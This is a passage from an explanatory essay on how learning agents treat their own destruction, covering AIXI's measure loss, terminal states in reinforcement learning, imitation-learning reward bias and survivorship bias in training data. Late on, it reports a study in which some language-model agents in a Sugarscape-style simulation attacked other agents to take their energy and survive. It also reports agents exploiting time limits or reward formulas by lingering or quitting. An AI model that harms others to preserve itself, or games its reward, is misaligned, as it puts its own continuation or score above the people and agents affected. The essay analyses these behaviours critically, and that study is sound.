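Treating the shortfall as death also gives 5. When 0 is the lowest possible reward, the worst way to fill the gap is with zeros forever, and a death state with reward 0 produces the same zeros. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, an agent that treats its shortfall as death therefore assigns the same values and makes the same choices as a pessimist that treats it as ignorance.

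They differ when the lowest reward is not 0. Subtracting 11 from every reward makes the lowest −11. The pessimist then assigns −11 to the missing half of RISKY's probability, values RISKY at −6 and presses SAFE. Subtracting the same amount from every reward never changes a pessimist's choices, because its probabilities sum to 1 however it fills the gap, so negative rewards alone don't make it seek death.

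The pessimist's choices depend instead on the lowest reward it considers possible. In the perilous environment, the safe action gives a reward of 1 each time, while the dangerous one gives 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the run. If 1 and 2 are the only possible rewards, the worst outcome the pessimist considers is receiving 1 forever. Always taking the dangerous action then guarantees it at least 1 at every step, plus an extra point at each step it survives, which is worth 1 + 1/3 = 4/3 in total. The safe action is worth 1, so the pessimist chooses the dangerous one. Adding 0 to the list of possible rewards lowers the value of the dangerous action to 2/3 and reverses the choice, even if the environment never gives a reward of 0.

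Nobody can calculate AIXI's values exactly, but under the pessimistic rule a program can approach them from below. It runs the hypotheses for longer and longer and treats any probability they have not yet assigned as the worst case. Each new output replaces the worst case with something no worse, so the estimate never falls. If the shortfall means death and rewards can be negative, a new output can lower the estimate, and this method fails. Wyeth and Hutter note that the pessimistic rule's advantage is limited, since existing methods for approximating AIXI need only a weaker property. Being easier to compute also doesn't make the ignorance interpretation more likely to be true.

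One can also keep the death interpretation without automatically assigning death a value of zero. Wyeth and Hutter generalise AIXI so that it can maximise almost any function of its history, whether or not that history ends. A designer can then decide what each ending is worth, but there is no longer a guarantee that a program can approach the values from below.

Wyeth and Hutter suggest looking for a well-justified form of normalisation, and do not claim that ignorance justifies pessimism. Normalisation leaves a real danger out of the forecast if the shortfall means death, but if the shortfall means ignorance, it only fills a gap using the programs that still make predictions. An agent that normalised would still value RISKY at 10, though, unless its hypotheses represented destruction in some other way, such as by predicting a blank screen and zero reward for ever after the weight lands.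 Treating the shortfall as ignorance therefore raises the anvil problem's question of whether AIXI would assign such hypotheses enough probability.

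## Why AIXI grows surer that it is safe the longer it survives

Unlike AIμ, which knows from the start how dangerous its environment is, AIXI has to estimate the danger from its history, which never includes its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that, on the path AIXI actually takes, its estimated chance of death tends to 0.

An environment is called safe if its measure loss is zero after every history, and risky otherwise. In a safe environment, AIXI's predictions approach the true probabilities, which sum to 1, so its estimated chance of death correctly tends to 0. Surprisingly, the estimate also tends to 0 in a risky environment.

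### The deathless twin

Normalising a risky environment turns it into a safe one, its deathless twin, which produces the same percepts in the same proportions but never stops. In the earlier example with the lights, the original environment gives green a probability of 1/2, red 1/4 and death 1/4.

Suppose AIXI gives some weight to both environments and then sees green. The original gave this a probability of 1/2 and the twin 2/3, so by Bayes' rule the weight of the original relative to the twin is multiplied by (1/2)/(2/3) = 3/4. If AIXI sees red instead, the factor is (1/4)/(1/3), which is also 3/4. The colour makes no difference, because the factor is always the original's probability that some percept arrives. After t steps,

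weight of original / weight of twin = starting ratio × (1 − L₁) × (1 − L₂) × … × (1 − Lₜ),

where Lₖ is the original's measure loss at step k. No factor is greater than 1, so the ratio never rises. It falls each time AIXI survives a real risk and stays the same when there was no risk. Only AIXI's death could count in favour of the original, and AIXI can't update on that. The more danger it comes through, the more it favours the twin, and the further its behaviour can move away from that of AIμ.

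The twin may start with less weight than the original, because AIXI's prior favours short programs and the twin needs an extra instruction to rescale the probabilities at every step. But that instruction is the same for every environment. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) gives the general rule that applying a computable transformation to something adds at most a fixed number of bits to its shortest description. If the instruction takes 20 bits, the twin starts with at least about a millionth of the original's weight. The twin catches up within 20 survivals if the agent faces a 1/2 chance of death at every step, and within about 1,380 if the chance is 1/100.

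Bensinger and his commenters disagreed about whether a program that ends is shorter than one that doesn't. If the agent survives a danger repeatedly, the answer affects only how long the twin takes to catch up. It matters much more for a danger the agent meets only once, such as an anvil.

### Why the estimate tends to zero

A third hypothesis with a smaller risk of death might also gain weight, so the twin's gain over the original does not by itself prove that AIXI stops expecting death. The full proof covers all the hypotheses at once, and its idea is easiest to see when the agent receives the same percept at every step it survives.

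Let w be the twin's starting weight. Before the run begins, AIXI assigns a probability of at least w to receiving n percepts in a row, because the twin predicts them with certainty. That probability is the product of AIXI's estimated chances of surviving each of the n steps. If its estimated chance of death stayed above 1% forever, the product would be below 0.99ⁿ, which eventually drops below w. So the estimate can't stay above 1%, or above any other fixed positive level.

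Over an endless run, the estimated chances of death add up to at most ln(1/w). For AIXI, this limit is K ln 2, or about 0.69 × K, where K is the length in bits of the twin's shortest program. As *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains, an infinite sum of positive numbers can be finite only if the numbers tend to zero. When chance affects the percepts, Martin and colleagues use a theorem by Ray Solomonoff that puts the same limit on the average sum of the squared differences between AIXI's probabilities and the twin's.

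The limit can be large. If the twin's shortest program has 1,000 bits, the estimated chances of death can add up to 693, so AIXI could put the risk above 1% at as many as 69,300 steps.

The argument should work for any Bayesian agent that gives the twin some weight, because Hutter gives the bound ln(1/w) for any prior. Martin and colleagues, however, say in a footnote that the proof relies on AIXI's prior and does not cover Bayesian agents in general. The argument doesn't work for an agent that considers only two possible survival chances, 1/2 and 9/10, because that agent gives the twin no weight. If it lives long enough, it will settle on 9/10 and go on expecting a one-in-ten chance of death at each step.

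The argument so far interprets measure loss as a chance of death, which Wyeth and Hutter doubt. If the missing probability in AIXI's predictions reflects only ignorance, the theorem means that it shrinks to zero along AIXI's actual history, which is not evidence about danger.

### Ten presses of RISKY

Suppose an agent has to press RISKY over and over, and gets 10 points each time it survives. It starts with a probability of 1/100 that the button is harmless and 99/100 that each press kills half the time. After ten survivals, the probability that the button is harmless is

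(1/100) / (1/100 + 99/100 × 1/1,024) ≈ 0.91.

| Presses survived | Probability that the button is harmless | Estimated chance that the next press kills |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 49.5% |
| 5 | 24% | 38% |
| 7 | 56% | 22% |
| 10 | 91% | 4.4% |
| 20 | 99.99% | 0.005% |

If the button is deadly and 1,024 such agents start pressing, on average one survives ten presses. That agent is then wrongly 91% sure that the button is harmless.

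The agent's reasoning is sound, even if its button is deadly, as a count of everyone who could be in its position shows. If the prior matches the real proportions, then of 102,400 agents, 1,024 have a harmless button and 101,376 have a deadly one. After ten presses, all 1,024 agents with a harmless button are alive, along with about 99 of the others. So about 91% of the 1,123 survivors have a harmless button, while an agent that refused to learn from its survival would still put the chance at 1%. An agent that survives a deadly button has made a correct inference from a misleading sample, like someone who knows that one coin in a hundred has two heads, gets ten heads in a row from a fair coin, and concludes that it is probably two-headed.

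AIXI only experiences histories in which it remains alive, which Martin and colleagues describe as an observation selection effect. That doesn't mean AIXI should correct for it, because survival is real evidence, as Thomas argued. Badly misled agents are also rare, because surviving a series of risks can raise the odds of "harmless" against "deadly" a thousandfold only if an agent with a deadly button had a one in a thousand chance of surviving.

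A mistake is more likely to be in the prior. The 91% is reliable only if about one button in a hundred really is harmless. AIXI's prior is based on the lengths of programs, and nothing guarantees that it matches how often dangers occur.

The shape of the prior also matters, as Hutter shows with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose an agent starts by treating every survival chance p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n survivals, it estimates the chance that the next press kills at 1/(n + 2), or 1/12 after ten. This estimate tends to 0 as n grows, but the agent always gives zero probability to the button never killing it, because its probability of surviving another k presses is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1), which shrinks to 0 as k grows. An agent that puts half of its prior on p = 1 and spreads the rest evenly is 11/12 sure after ten survivals that the button is harmless,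 and puts the risk of the next press at only 1/144. AIXI is more like the second agent. It gives some weight to every computable value of p, and 1 is a very simple value, so AIXI can come to believe that it will live for ever.

### "With probability 1" when nobody survives for ever

The paper's theorem is that AIXI's estimated chance of death tends to 0 "with probability 1" under the true environment as the number of steps grows without limit. This claim is strange when the agent keeps pressing a deadly RISKY button, because the chance of surviving n presses is 1/2ⁿ and no agent survives for ever.

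Wyeth and Hutter define the phrase precisely by constructing a single probability measure over finite and infinite histories. The probability that a history ends at a particular point is the probability of getting that far and then dying. With RISKY, the run ends at the first press with probability 1/2, at the second with probability 1/4 and so on. These probabilities add up to 1, so endless histories have probability 0. Any claim about what happens in endless histories is then true with probability 1, including the claim that the agent's estimated chance of death tends to 1.

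The proof begins with the same difficulty. Martin and colleagues add up the squared differences between AIXI's predictions and the twin's, weighting each history by its true probability. With RISKY, the total weight of the surviving histories halves at every step, so the sum can't exceed 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. The sum would be finite even for an agent that never changed its mind, so we can't infer anything about the agent's beliefs from its being finite.

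The next line of the proof replaces the true probabilities with the twin's, which are never smaller, and shows that the sum is still at most K ln 2. Nobody dies in the twin, so the total probability of the histories stays at 1 at every step, and an agent that kept expecting death half the time would now have an infinite sum. Therefore, under the twin's probabilities, AIXI's estimate tends to 0 in almost all endless histories.

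This also applies to real agents that have survived for a long but finite time. If the risk is the same at every step regardless of what has happened before, the twin's probabilities for the first n steps are the true probabilities among agents that survive n steps. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* shows that if the sum has a finite limit c, differences larger than ε occur at most c/ε² times on average. So among agents that survive n steps, the average number of large differences between their predictions and the twin's has a bound that does not grow with n.

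The match is no longer exact when the danger depends on what happened earlier. Suppose the agent sees the result of a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, every later press is harmless, and if it lands tails, each press kills half the time. The twin gives heads a probability of 1/2, but among agents that survive ten presses after the toss, 1,024 out of 1,025 saw heads. Normalisation works one step at a time, so it ignores that agents that saw tails were less likely to survive.

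In some risky environments, an agent can survive for ever. Suppose the chance of death is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on. The chance of never dying is then 1/2, so the theorem applies to a case that can actually occur. But the true risk of death at each step also tends to 0, so AIXI ends up with the right estimate. It doesn't even have to reject the true environment, whose weight relative to the twin only halves over the endless run.

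More generally, if the chances of death along an agent's path add up to infinity, the agent will die at some point with probability 1. Agents that survive for ever must therefore, with probability 1, have faced risks that shrank towards zero. So if we use only the true probabilities, the theorem never describes an agent that lives for ever with a false sense of security. Agents with a false sense of security have been lucky so far and will probably die soon, and the bound under the twin describes them.

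Using the twin to decide which endless histories are typical is also a choice. *Randomness and Semi-measures* (Bienvenu, Hölzl and colleagues, 2013) examines what counts as a typical infinite output of a program that reads random bits and may stop before it has written an infinite sequence. One approach trims the semimeasure to the part that belongs to infinite outputs, but for RISKY this leaves zero everywhere. For one program that almost never writes an infinite sequence, one definition gives exactly one typical infinite output, while the trimmed measure gives none. Bienvenu and colleagues considered one candidate definition promising, but none was clearly the best.

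### The cliff that AIXI never jumps from

AIXI's estimate tends to 0 only for the actions it takes. Martin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can stay where it is, which is perfectly safe, or jump off a cliff, which is certain to kill it. AIXI never jumps, and while it stays, the true environment has no measure loss, so the ratio between the original and the twin doesn't change. Even after a million steps, AIXI can still believe that jumping would kill it.

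In Martin and colleagues' terms, AIXI learns that it will live for ever, but not necessarily that it is immortal, because immortality would mean surviving any action it could take, not just the ones it does take.

An agent that can choose between SAFE and RISKY may also never test its belief. If it gives a probability of 1/100 that RISKY is harmless, pressing RISKY is worth 10 × 0.505 = 5.05 points, against 6 for SAFE. An agent that considers only its next reward therefore presses SAFE every time, and its belief about RISKY never changes. But if someone makes it press RISKY five times and it survives, it puts the risk of dying on the next press at 38%. RISKY is now worth 6.2 points, so the agent goes on pressing it by choice. AIμ, which knows that the button is deadly, would go back to SAFE.

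The claim that AIXI never jumps holds only if its prior already makes the cliff look dangerous enough. Suppose staying gives 1 point per step, and the agent believes that jumping kills with probability 1/10 and otherwise leads to 2 points per step. Jumping then looks 1.8 times as good as staying, so the agent jumps, and if the fall is in fact fatal, it never finds out. The anvil problem left open whether AIXI's prior is cautious enough. The twin doesn't help answer this, because normalisation is undefined where death is certain and somebody has to decide what the twin predicts after a jump.

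Martin and colleagues add that AIXI becomes sure it is immortal only by taking risky actions and surviving. But surviving one risk can also change its beliefs about another. Imagine that the agent often crosses an icy bridge, where each crossing kills with probability 1/100, and never goes near the cliff. It starts with these beliefs:

- 90% that the bridge and the cliff can both kill it
- 9% that only the cliff can
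- 1% that nothing can

After two thousand crossings, AIXI has practically ruled out that the bridge is dangerous. The other two hypotheses predicted its survival with certainty, so they keep their ratio of 9 to 1. Its belief that the cliff is deadly has fallen from 99% to 90%, although it has learned nothing about the cliff. If it had started with 1% on "only the cliff" and 9% on "nothing", the same crossings would have lowered that belief from 91% to 10%. AIXI's prior favours whichever of these two hypotheses has the shorter program, and a world in which nothing kills the agent may well be simpler to describe than one in which only the cliff does. More evidence about falling, such as what happens to rocks that go over the edge, might restore its caution if AIXI gives enough weight to hypotheses on which the same would happen to its own hardware.

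## Trained systems, whose failures are recorded by someone else

AIXI has a single run to learn from and never observes how it ends. Most agents trained in practice go through thousands or millions of runs, called *episodes*. A training program starts the agent in an environment, usually a simulated one, lets it act until the episode ends, adjusts it according to the result and starts again. If the agent walks off a cliff, the program can use the record of the fall to make another one less likely.

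In the two-button choice, a program that tries RISKY many times also records the presses that destroy the agent, scoring each one 0. It therefore computes the correct average for RISKY and trains the agent to press SAFE. The agent doesn't need a hypothesis in which its percepts stop, or any concept of destruction, because the program has already included the destroyed agents in the average. This works only if the program receives the outcomes in which agents are destroyed and gives them the right value.

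### How an ending enters the update

Many reinforcement learning methods estimate the value of each state, which is the total reward the agent can expect from there on. After a step that gives reward r and leads to a new state s′, the program moves its estimate for the old state towards a target:

- target = r + γ × V(s′) if the episode goes on
- target = r if the episode ends in a terminal state.

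Here V(s′) is the current estimate for the new state, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts future rewards. A terminal state, such as a fall or a crash, ends the task itself. The program adds no future reward there, so the end is worth zero, as it is for AIXI when measure loss is interpreted as death.

Suppose a robot earns 1 point for every step it walks, and γ is 0.99. Walking forever is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. A step has a target of 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 if the robot keeps walking afterward, but only 1 if it falls. This 99-point difference is enough to teach the robot to avoid falling, so the program doesn't need a separate penalty for falls.

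Trainers also cut episodes short so that the agent starts afresh in many different situations. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, examined what happens when a program treats such a time limit as a death. A robot that is walking well when the limit arrives gets a target of 1, although the same stride earlier in the episode had a target of 100. The time remaining isn't part of the robot's input, so its estimate settles between the two. The fix is to add γ × V(s′) when the time limit ended the episode and to leave it out only when the environment did. With this change, a simulated one-legged robot trained on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps.

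When the time limit is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time it has left. When Pardo and his co-authors gave the hopping robot this information, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain some distance. The fall that would have followed didn't reduce its reward, because no reward was available after the limit. In a small grid world with three steps per episode, an agent that wasn't given the remaining time kept heading for goals it couldn't reach in time, because it expected rewards from beyond the limit.

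Treating a death as a time limit would cause a similar error. The program would add V(s′) for the fallen robot, but no episode ever continues from that state, so no later reward would correct the estimate. Like f in the anvil problem, V(s′) would forecast a reward that never arrives. If the program estimated V(s′) from similar states in which the robot was still upright, the estimate might be close to 100, and training would do little to discourage falling.

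Gym, a software library of training environments, used to report both kinds of ending with a single "done" signal. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* explains that the software has reported "terminated" and "truncated" separately since version 0.26, and that the program should leave out future reward only after a termination. Someone still has to decide which endings belong in each category. The guide lists a robot falling down as a termination and a robot going out of bounds as a truncation. The second classification is sensible if the boundary is a line on the floor, but less so if it is the edge of a roof. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) confirmed that handling time limits correctly improves results on walking tasks, and noted that researchers often overlook the choice or don't document it.

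### Agents that linger and agents that quit

When the value of the end is fixed at zero, an agent tries to reach it if the other rewards are negative and avoid it if they are positive, as AIXI does. This caused unintended problems in imitation learning, because a program learns the rewards from an expert's demonstrations and a designer may not notice whether they are positive or negative.

One such method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a classifier, the discriminator, to tell the expert's moves from the agent's. It outputs a number D between 0 and 1, and the agent earns more reward for moves with a higher D, which look more like the expert's. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that the two usual formulas for this reward have opposite biases. The reward −log(1 − D) is never negative, so the agent can add to its total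 by prolonging the task. If the reward is log D, which is never positive, each extra step lowers its total, and the agent tries to finish early, even by failing.

The paper's example of lingering has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. A learner could instead return once from the second state to the first before finishing. The discriminator gives this step back a reward of nearly 0, because the expert never takes it. But the learner then repeats the first step, which earns about 0.3, and still receives about 0.48 for reaching the goal. With γ at 0.99, the total discounted reward is about 1.06 for the detour and only 0.77 for the expert's route.

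On tasks that reward staying upright, the same bias can look like skill. Kostrikov and his colleagues gave the hopping robot an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for every move, so the robot earned the same positive reward at each step whatever it did. Without any demonstrations, it reached about a third of the expert's score, more than an agent that had copied the expert's moves directly. A fairly good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned anything from the expert.

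Quitting is most likely early in training, when the learner's moves are easy to tell from an expert's. At that stage, even a reward formula that allows both positive and negative rewards gives mostly negative ones, and the learner often ends the episode to avoid them. Robot designers who write their own rewards guard against this by rewarding the robot for continuing. *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (2025) includes a survival reward for this reason, and *HuMBLE* (2026) adds a constant positive reward at every step.

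Kostrikov and his colleagues replace the automatic zero with a learned reward. When an episode ends, the program adds an end state, such as death, and the discriminator scores it like any other state. If its reward is e at every step, the end is worth γe/(1 − γ), or 99e when γ is 0.99. The reward is high if the expert usually reaches that end state and low if the expert avoids it, so the expert's behaviour sets d in the two-button choice. On tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push blocks quickly, an agent with the always-positive reward failed completely despite having 600 demonstrations, while the repaired version soon learned to imitate them.

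*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) notes that the repair has difficulty when an episode can end in several ways and only some of them count as success. This happens because the program marks every ending with the same flag. Kostrikov and his co-authors found that calculating the value of the end directly from the formula was less stable than learning it step by step, though *LS-IQ* (2023) later used the direct calculation in a related method.

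Developers of the software library imitation recommend avoiding the problem by giving every episode the same length, and by default the library does not train GAIL and similar methods otherwise. They recommend this because the repair removes the bias, but when an episode ends still gives information about the reward. If an episode ends as soon as a pole falls over, an algorithm can solve the task by learning only whether rewards are positive or negative. An episode of fixed length continues after the pole falls, so the agent observes what follows its failure.

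### Where the selection comes back

A program trained on every failure can still discard the information those failures contain. *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in contrastive reinforcement learning, a method for teaching robots to reach goals without hand-written rewards. The program takes an action from a past episode, picks a state that the robot reached later, and treats that state as a goal the action helps to reach. Because no states follow a crash, the program picks from those before it and applies the normalisation described earlier, scaling their total weight up to 1 however few there are.

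Li and his colleagues call the weight before scaling the *survival mass*. For an episode with n states left before the crash, it is 1 − γⁿ. With γ at 0.99, an action that leads to a crash after ten more states has a survival mass of about 0.10, and one followed by 500 safe states has about 0.99. Scaling both weights up to 1 multiplies the first by more than ten and hardly changes the second. Robots trained this way may learn from their early crashes to crash again, or may race to the goal and fall over as soon as they arrive.

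The repaired method weights each episode by its survival mass during learning. It also trains a small network to predict the survival mass of each action, and includes that prediction in the action's score. In all twelve simulated tasks, the robots survived longer on average and spent more time at the goal, though the gain in time at the goal was modest in three. A simulated humanoid that had to avoid a large pitfall spent 474 of 1,000 steps at its goal, up from 8. In five tasks, however, the added caution reduced the share of episodes in which the robot reached the goal at all.

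When the two changes were tested separately on one humanoid task, with smaller networks, weighting the episodes raised the time at the goal from 14 steps to 28, while including survival in the score raised it to 289. Most of the poor performance therefore came from comparing actions as if the robot were sure to survive them, the mistake that makes RISKY look worth 10.

Other systems never receive data about the failures. Self-driving cars can use *world models*, programs that generate video of what would happen if the car took a certain path. Developers train them on recordings of real driving, in which the drivers almost always brake or swerve in time. The crashes are missing for the same reason as Wald's bombers, so the model learns to predict that dangerous situations end safely.

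*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested this on 100 dashcam scenes that ended in a collision. Starting half a second before impact, two existing models, Vista and GEM, generated a collision in only 9 and 12 of the scenes. In the rest, the other vehicle might vanish or speed away, or the car might leave the path the testers gave it. A new model trained on accident videos as well as ordinary driving generated a collision in 86 of the scenes. It also generated a collision in 8% of the harmless clips from the same collection of videos, compared with 2% for the older models.

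The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the accident videos, because the new model also had a training rule that emphasised nearby road users. It had also learned from the same video collection that supplied the test scenes, although its low rate of false alarms suggests it was responding to more than the look of the footage. The difference between the models affected decisions when the researchers used them to decide whether to brake for a pedestrian dummy crossing the road. After the dummy had started to cross, the new model led to braking in all 30 decisions, and Vista in 30% of them. Before the crossing, the new model braked too early three times and Vista made no mistakes.

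Lost logs could produce the same bias without anyone choosing the data. If each robot stores its own record and uploads it only at the end of a run, the records of robots destroyed by RISKY are lost. The program could correct for this, as Wald did, given the number of runs started. But failed connections can also cause missing records. If 1,000 robots press RISKY and 600 records are missing, the survival chance could be as low as 40% or considerably higher, and narrowing it down requires other evidence, such as a search for the missing robots.

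An agent that continues to learn after its release may have no outside program to restart it. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) studies robots that learn without resets, where any fixed risk of irreversible failure per step makes failure almost certain over enough steps. At 1% per step, only about 37% of robots would get through 100 steps and fewer than 1% would get through 500. A robot may also keep running after such a failure without recognising it. If it drops an object out of reach, its camera keeps showing the same still scene, and some methods for detecting irreversible change can't distinguish this from an object that is harmlessly at rest. The robot still receives percepts, but it can no longer learn how to do its task from them.

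### Failed runs of language-model agents

Some agents use a language model to choose their actions, such as clicking a link or running a command. A simple way to train one is to collect many runs, keep the successful ones and train the model to imitate them. This need not make the model reckless, because actions that destroy agents leave fewer examples to imitate. Suppose agents press SAFE in 1,000 runs and RISKY in another 1,000, and the program keeps every run in which the agent survives. It keeps 1,000 presses of SAFE and about 500 of RISKY, so a model that imitates them presses SAFE two times in three. After another round, it presses SAFE four times in five.

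This protection disappears if the program keeps only the runs with the highest scores, since these are all presses of RISKY, or if somebody balances the data by taking the same number of examples of each button. A filter for success would also keep successful runs that are poor examples. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, cites earlier work that found many passing runs had succeeded through brittle trial and error and called them "Lucky Passes".

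Researchers have also proposed ways to use the failed runs. *PALADIN* (2025) argues that agents are brittle when their training ignores failures such as timeouts and faulty outputs, and builds over 50,000 examples of agents recovering from errors. *SENTINEL* (2026) analyses an agent's failures to find recurring mistakes, then generates new training tasks that target them. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026), a second model acts as the kind of outside recorder that AIXI lacks. It reads past runs, each marked as a success or a failure, and rewrites the agent's instructions.

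Failures are most obviously useful for predicting consequences. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) trains a model to predict what an action will lead to, using about 4,000 runs on science tasks and websites. The training data includes failed runs because they show what follows a bad action. A model trained only on successes would resemble the driving models that could not generate a crash.

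Another approach relabels failures as successes. *AgentHER* (2026) looks for a different goal that a failed run did achieve and stores the run as a good example of reaching that goal. *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (2025) has the model write improved versions of failed attempts for goals it could have reached, and reports results up to 80% better than a plain agent's. That figure measures the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the failures contributed. Relabelling can also hide a disaster. If a run found the right file and then deleted a database, it becomes a good example of finding a file, and the deletion is lost unless the program stores it separately.

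Showing a model its failure can make the model more likely to repeat it. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) left failed commands and their error messages in the text that six small language models read before their next move. The probability of repeating the failed command rose from 0.06 to 0.54, mostly because the models copied it from that text. These models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems have, and the experiment concerned what a model reads while working, not what it learns in training. Still, it shows that a record of a failure is useful only if the system receiving it uses it to avoid repeating the failure.

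### What language models do when told they can die

Before anyone lets a language model control anything, it has been trained on a great deal of text about death, written by people who had seen or heard of others dying. If a prompt describes an action as fatal, the model can take this into account without having tried it.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put eight models in a simulated world based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of creatures that gather food on a grid. An agent uses 2 units of energy when it moves and 1 when it stays put. The prompt explains that an agent whose energy runs out will "die" and disappear from the world, and that agents can share energy or kill each other to take it. It does not instruct them to survive.

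In one experiment, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. Masumori and Ikegami then added one sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%.

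In another experiment, agents were instructed to fetch a treasure to the north within 20 steps. When the route was safe, seven of the eight models always complied, and GPT-4o-mini complied half the time. In the other version, the prompt included a warning that the route crossed poison and that an agent that stepped on it would die soon.

| Model | Complied, safe route | Complied, deadly route |
|---|---|---|
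| GPT-4o | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% |

All these percentages are multiples of one sixth, so each condition may have had as few as six trials. With six trials each, GPT-4o would have attacked in five trials under one condition and one under the other. If the added sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise about 8% of the time.

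Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on human writing gives language models something like a survival instinct. They suggest that GPT-4o attacked less in the "game" because its attacks in the original version reflected a real instinct. But the model may be continuing whatever kind of story the prompt resembles, which would explain the result at least as well. Stories about starving creatures that can kill each other often include a killing. An instinct that mostly disappears after one added sentence would also be weak.

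The poison experiment is easier to relate to the two-button choice. The prompt sets the chance of surviving the deadly route at practically zero, but it doesn't specify how bad dying would be compared with failing at the task. The models had to supply d themselves, and behaved as if they had chosen different values. Three of them walked into the poison every time. They could evidently represent their own death, since the prompt described it, and went ahead either because of the instruction or because they gave the simulated death little weight.

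## Which errors each kind of agent inherits

A language model that walks onto the poison could have gone wrong in four ways. It might not connect the word "die" with the end of its run, give little weight to that end, treat the warning as false, or plan only for the outcomes in which it survives to carry the treasure. Any agent that presses RISKY could have gone wrong in the same ways.

The arguments about death fall into the same categories. The anvil problem concerns an agent whose model does not include its own destruction. Epicurus argued about d, the value of destruction. Researchers who study past catastrophes disagree about how to estimate p, the chance of survival. Quantum immortality, the claim that one should always expect to find oneself alive if the many-worlds interpretation is true, concerns which outcomes to average over.

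### Four agents that press the same button

An agent with no hypothesis in which its percepts stop might forecast 10 points for the moment after the weight lands, and so value RISKY at 10. An agent that assigns 4 points to its own destruction values RISKY at 7. An agent that thinks it has a 90% chance of surviving values it at 9. An agent that knows the true chance and assigns zero to its destruction values it at 10 if it averages only over the outcomes it survives. Each agent makes only one error, and all four press RISKY.

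Their presses look the same, but two tests help to tell them apart. The first is to ask each agent how many of a thousand other machines would survive one press. The overconfident agent predicts 900 and the others predict 500. Even the agent that can't model its own end gets this right, because it can observe the wrecks of other machines as it observes anything else.

If a score of −100 replaces whatever value each agent gave destruction, the agent that had valued it at 4 now values RISKY at −45 and presses SAFE. The overconfident agent also presses SAFE, because it now values RISKY at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, although its estimate of p is as bad as before. The agent that drops fatal outcomes drops the penalty with them and still values RISKY at 10. The penalty can't affect the agent without the event either, because that agent has no outcome to apply it to.

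Each agent is consistent, so none of the four errors implies another. The overconfident agent also shows that one number can hide a mistake in another. The penalty makes it choose correctly, but for a bad reason, and reducing the penalty to 20 would make it choose RISKY again.

### Why would anyone ignore the fatal outcome?

Suppose a radioactive atom determines whether RISKY drops its weight. According to the many-worlds interpretation, pressing RISKY then leads to one branch where the agent collects 10 points and another where the weight crushes it. Each branch has a *branch weight* of 1/2. This is the squared amplitude that quantum theory assigns to the branch, and it is used as a probability.

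The philosopher Peter J. Lewis described a human version of this gamble, which Papineau sets out and criticises in *Why you don't want to get in the box with Schrödinger's cat*. Somebody invites you to spend an hour in the box with the cat. There is a 50% chance that an atom decays and poison fills the box. If you refuse, you risk an unpleasant but non-fatal punishment. Lewis argued that many-worlds and the closely related many minds theory imply that you should get in, because your only successor will come out unharmed.

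Papineau points out that this follows only if you should count what happens to your successors and nothing else. If you should count every outcome, whether or not a successor is there to experience it, you should make the same choices under many-worlds as under ordinary thinking. He considers three possible reasons for counting only successors, which correspond to three of the four questions about RISKY.

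One possible reason is that only experiences have value, so an outcome without any can be ignored. Papineau rejects this reasoning, which resembles Epicurus's view. Choices depend on how outcomes compare, not on the numbers assigned to them, and an outcome that lacks your future experiences is worth less than one that contains them. He adds that someone can sensibly care whether a secret garden flourishes after his death, even if nobody will ever enjoy it. The argument for ignoring outcomes without experiences would also apply in a world that doesn't branch, where it would make any gamble with a painless death seem to have no downside.

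*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, a preprint sympathetic to the idea, agrees that hedonism can't be the reason, because quantum immortality then wouldn't depend on many-worlds. It maintains that believers discard fatal outcomes rather than scoring them as zero. In the two-button example, RISKY is worth 5 if fatal outcomes are scored as zero and 10 if they are discarded. So Epicurus's view of death doesn't lead to belief in quantum immortality. The belief doesn't require his view either, because someone can think annihilation would be terrible and still never expect it.

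Another possible reason is that the fatal branch doesn't exist. On some versions of the many minds theory, the future divides into definite branches only where there are minds to experience them. Papineau accepts that you would then have no reason to stay out of the box, though he thinks most versions don't include this claim. This is close to the anvil agent's situation, except that the event missing from the agent's model does happen.

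Other people's experiences might keep the fatal branch in existence, much as a training program's records preserve the runs of destroyed robots. But Papineau remarks that it would be little comfort if, under the theory, the box was dangerous but an action likely to destroy all sentient life was not.

Papineau's remaining reason concerns probabilities and is the one that reappears in artificial agents. We first need to separate it from the question of what survival shows, which none of his three reasons addresses.

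### Looking back at a gamble

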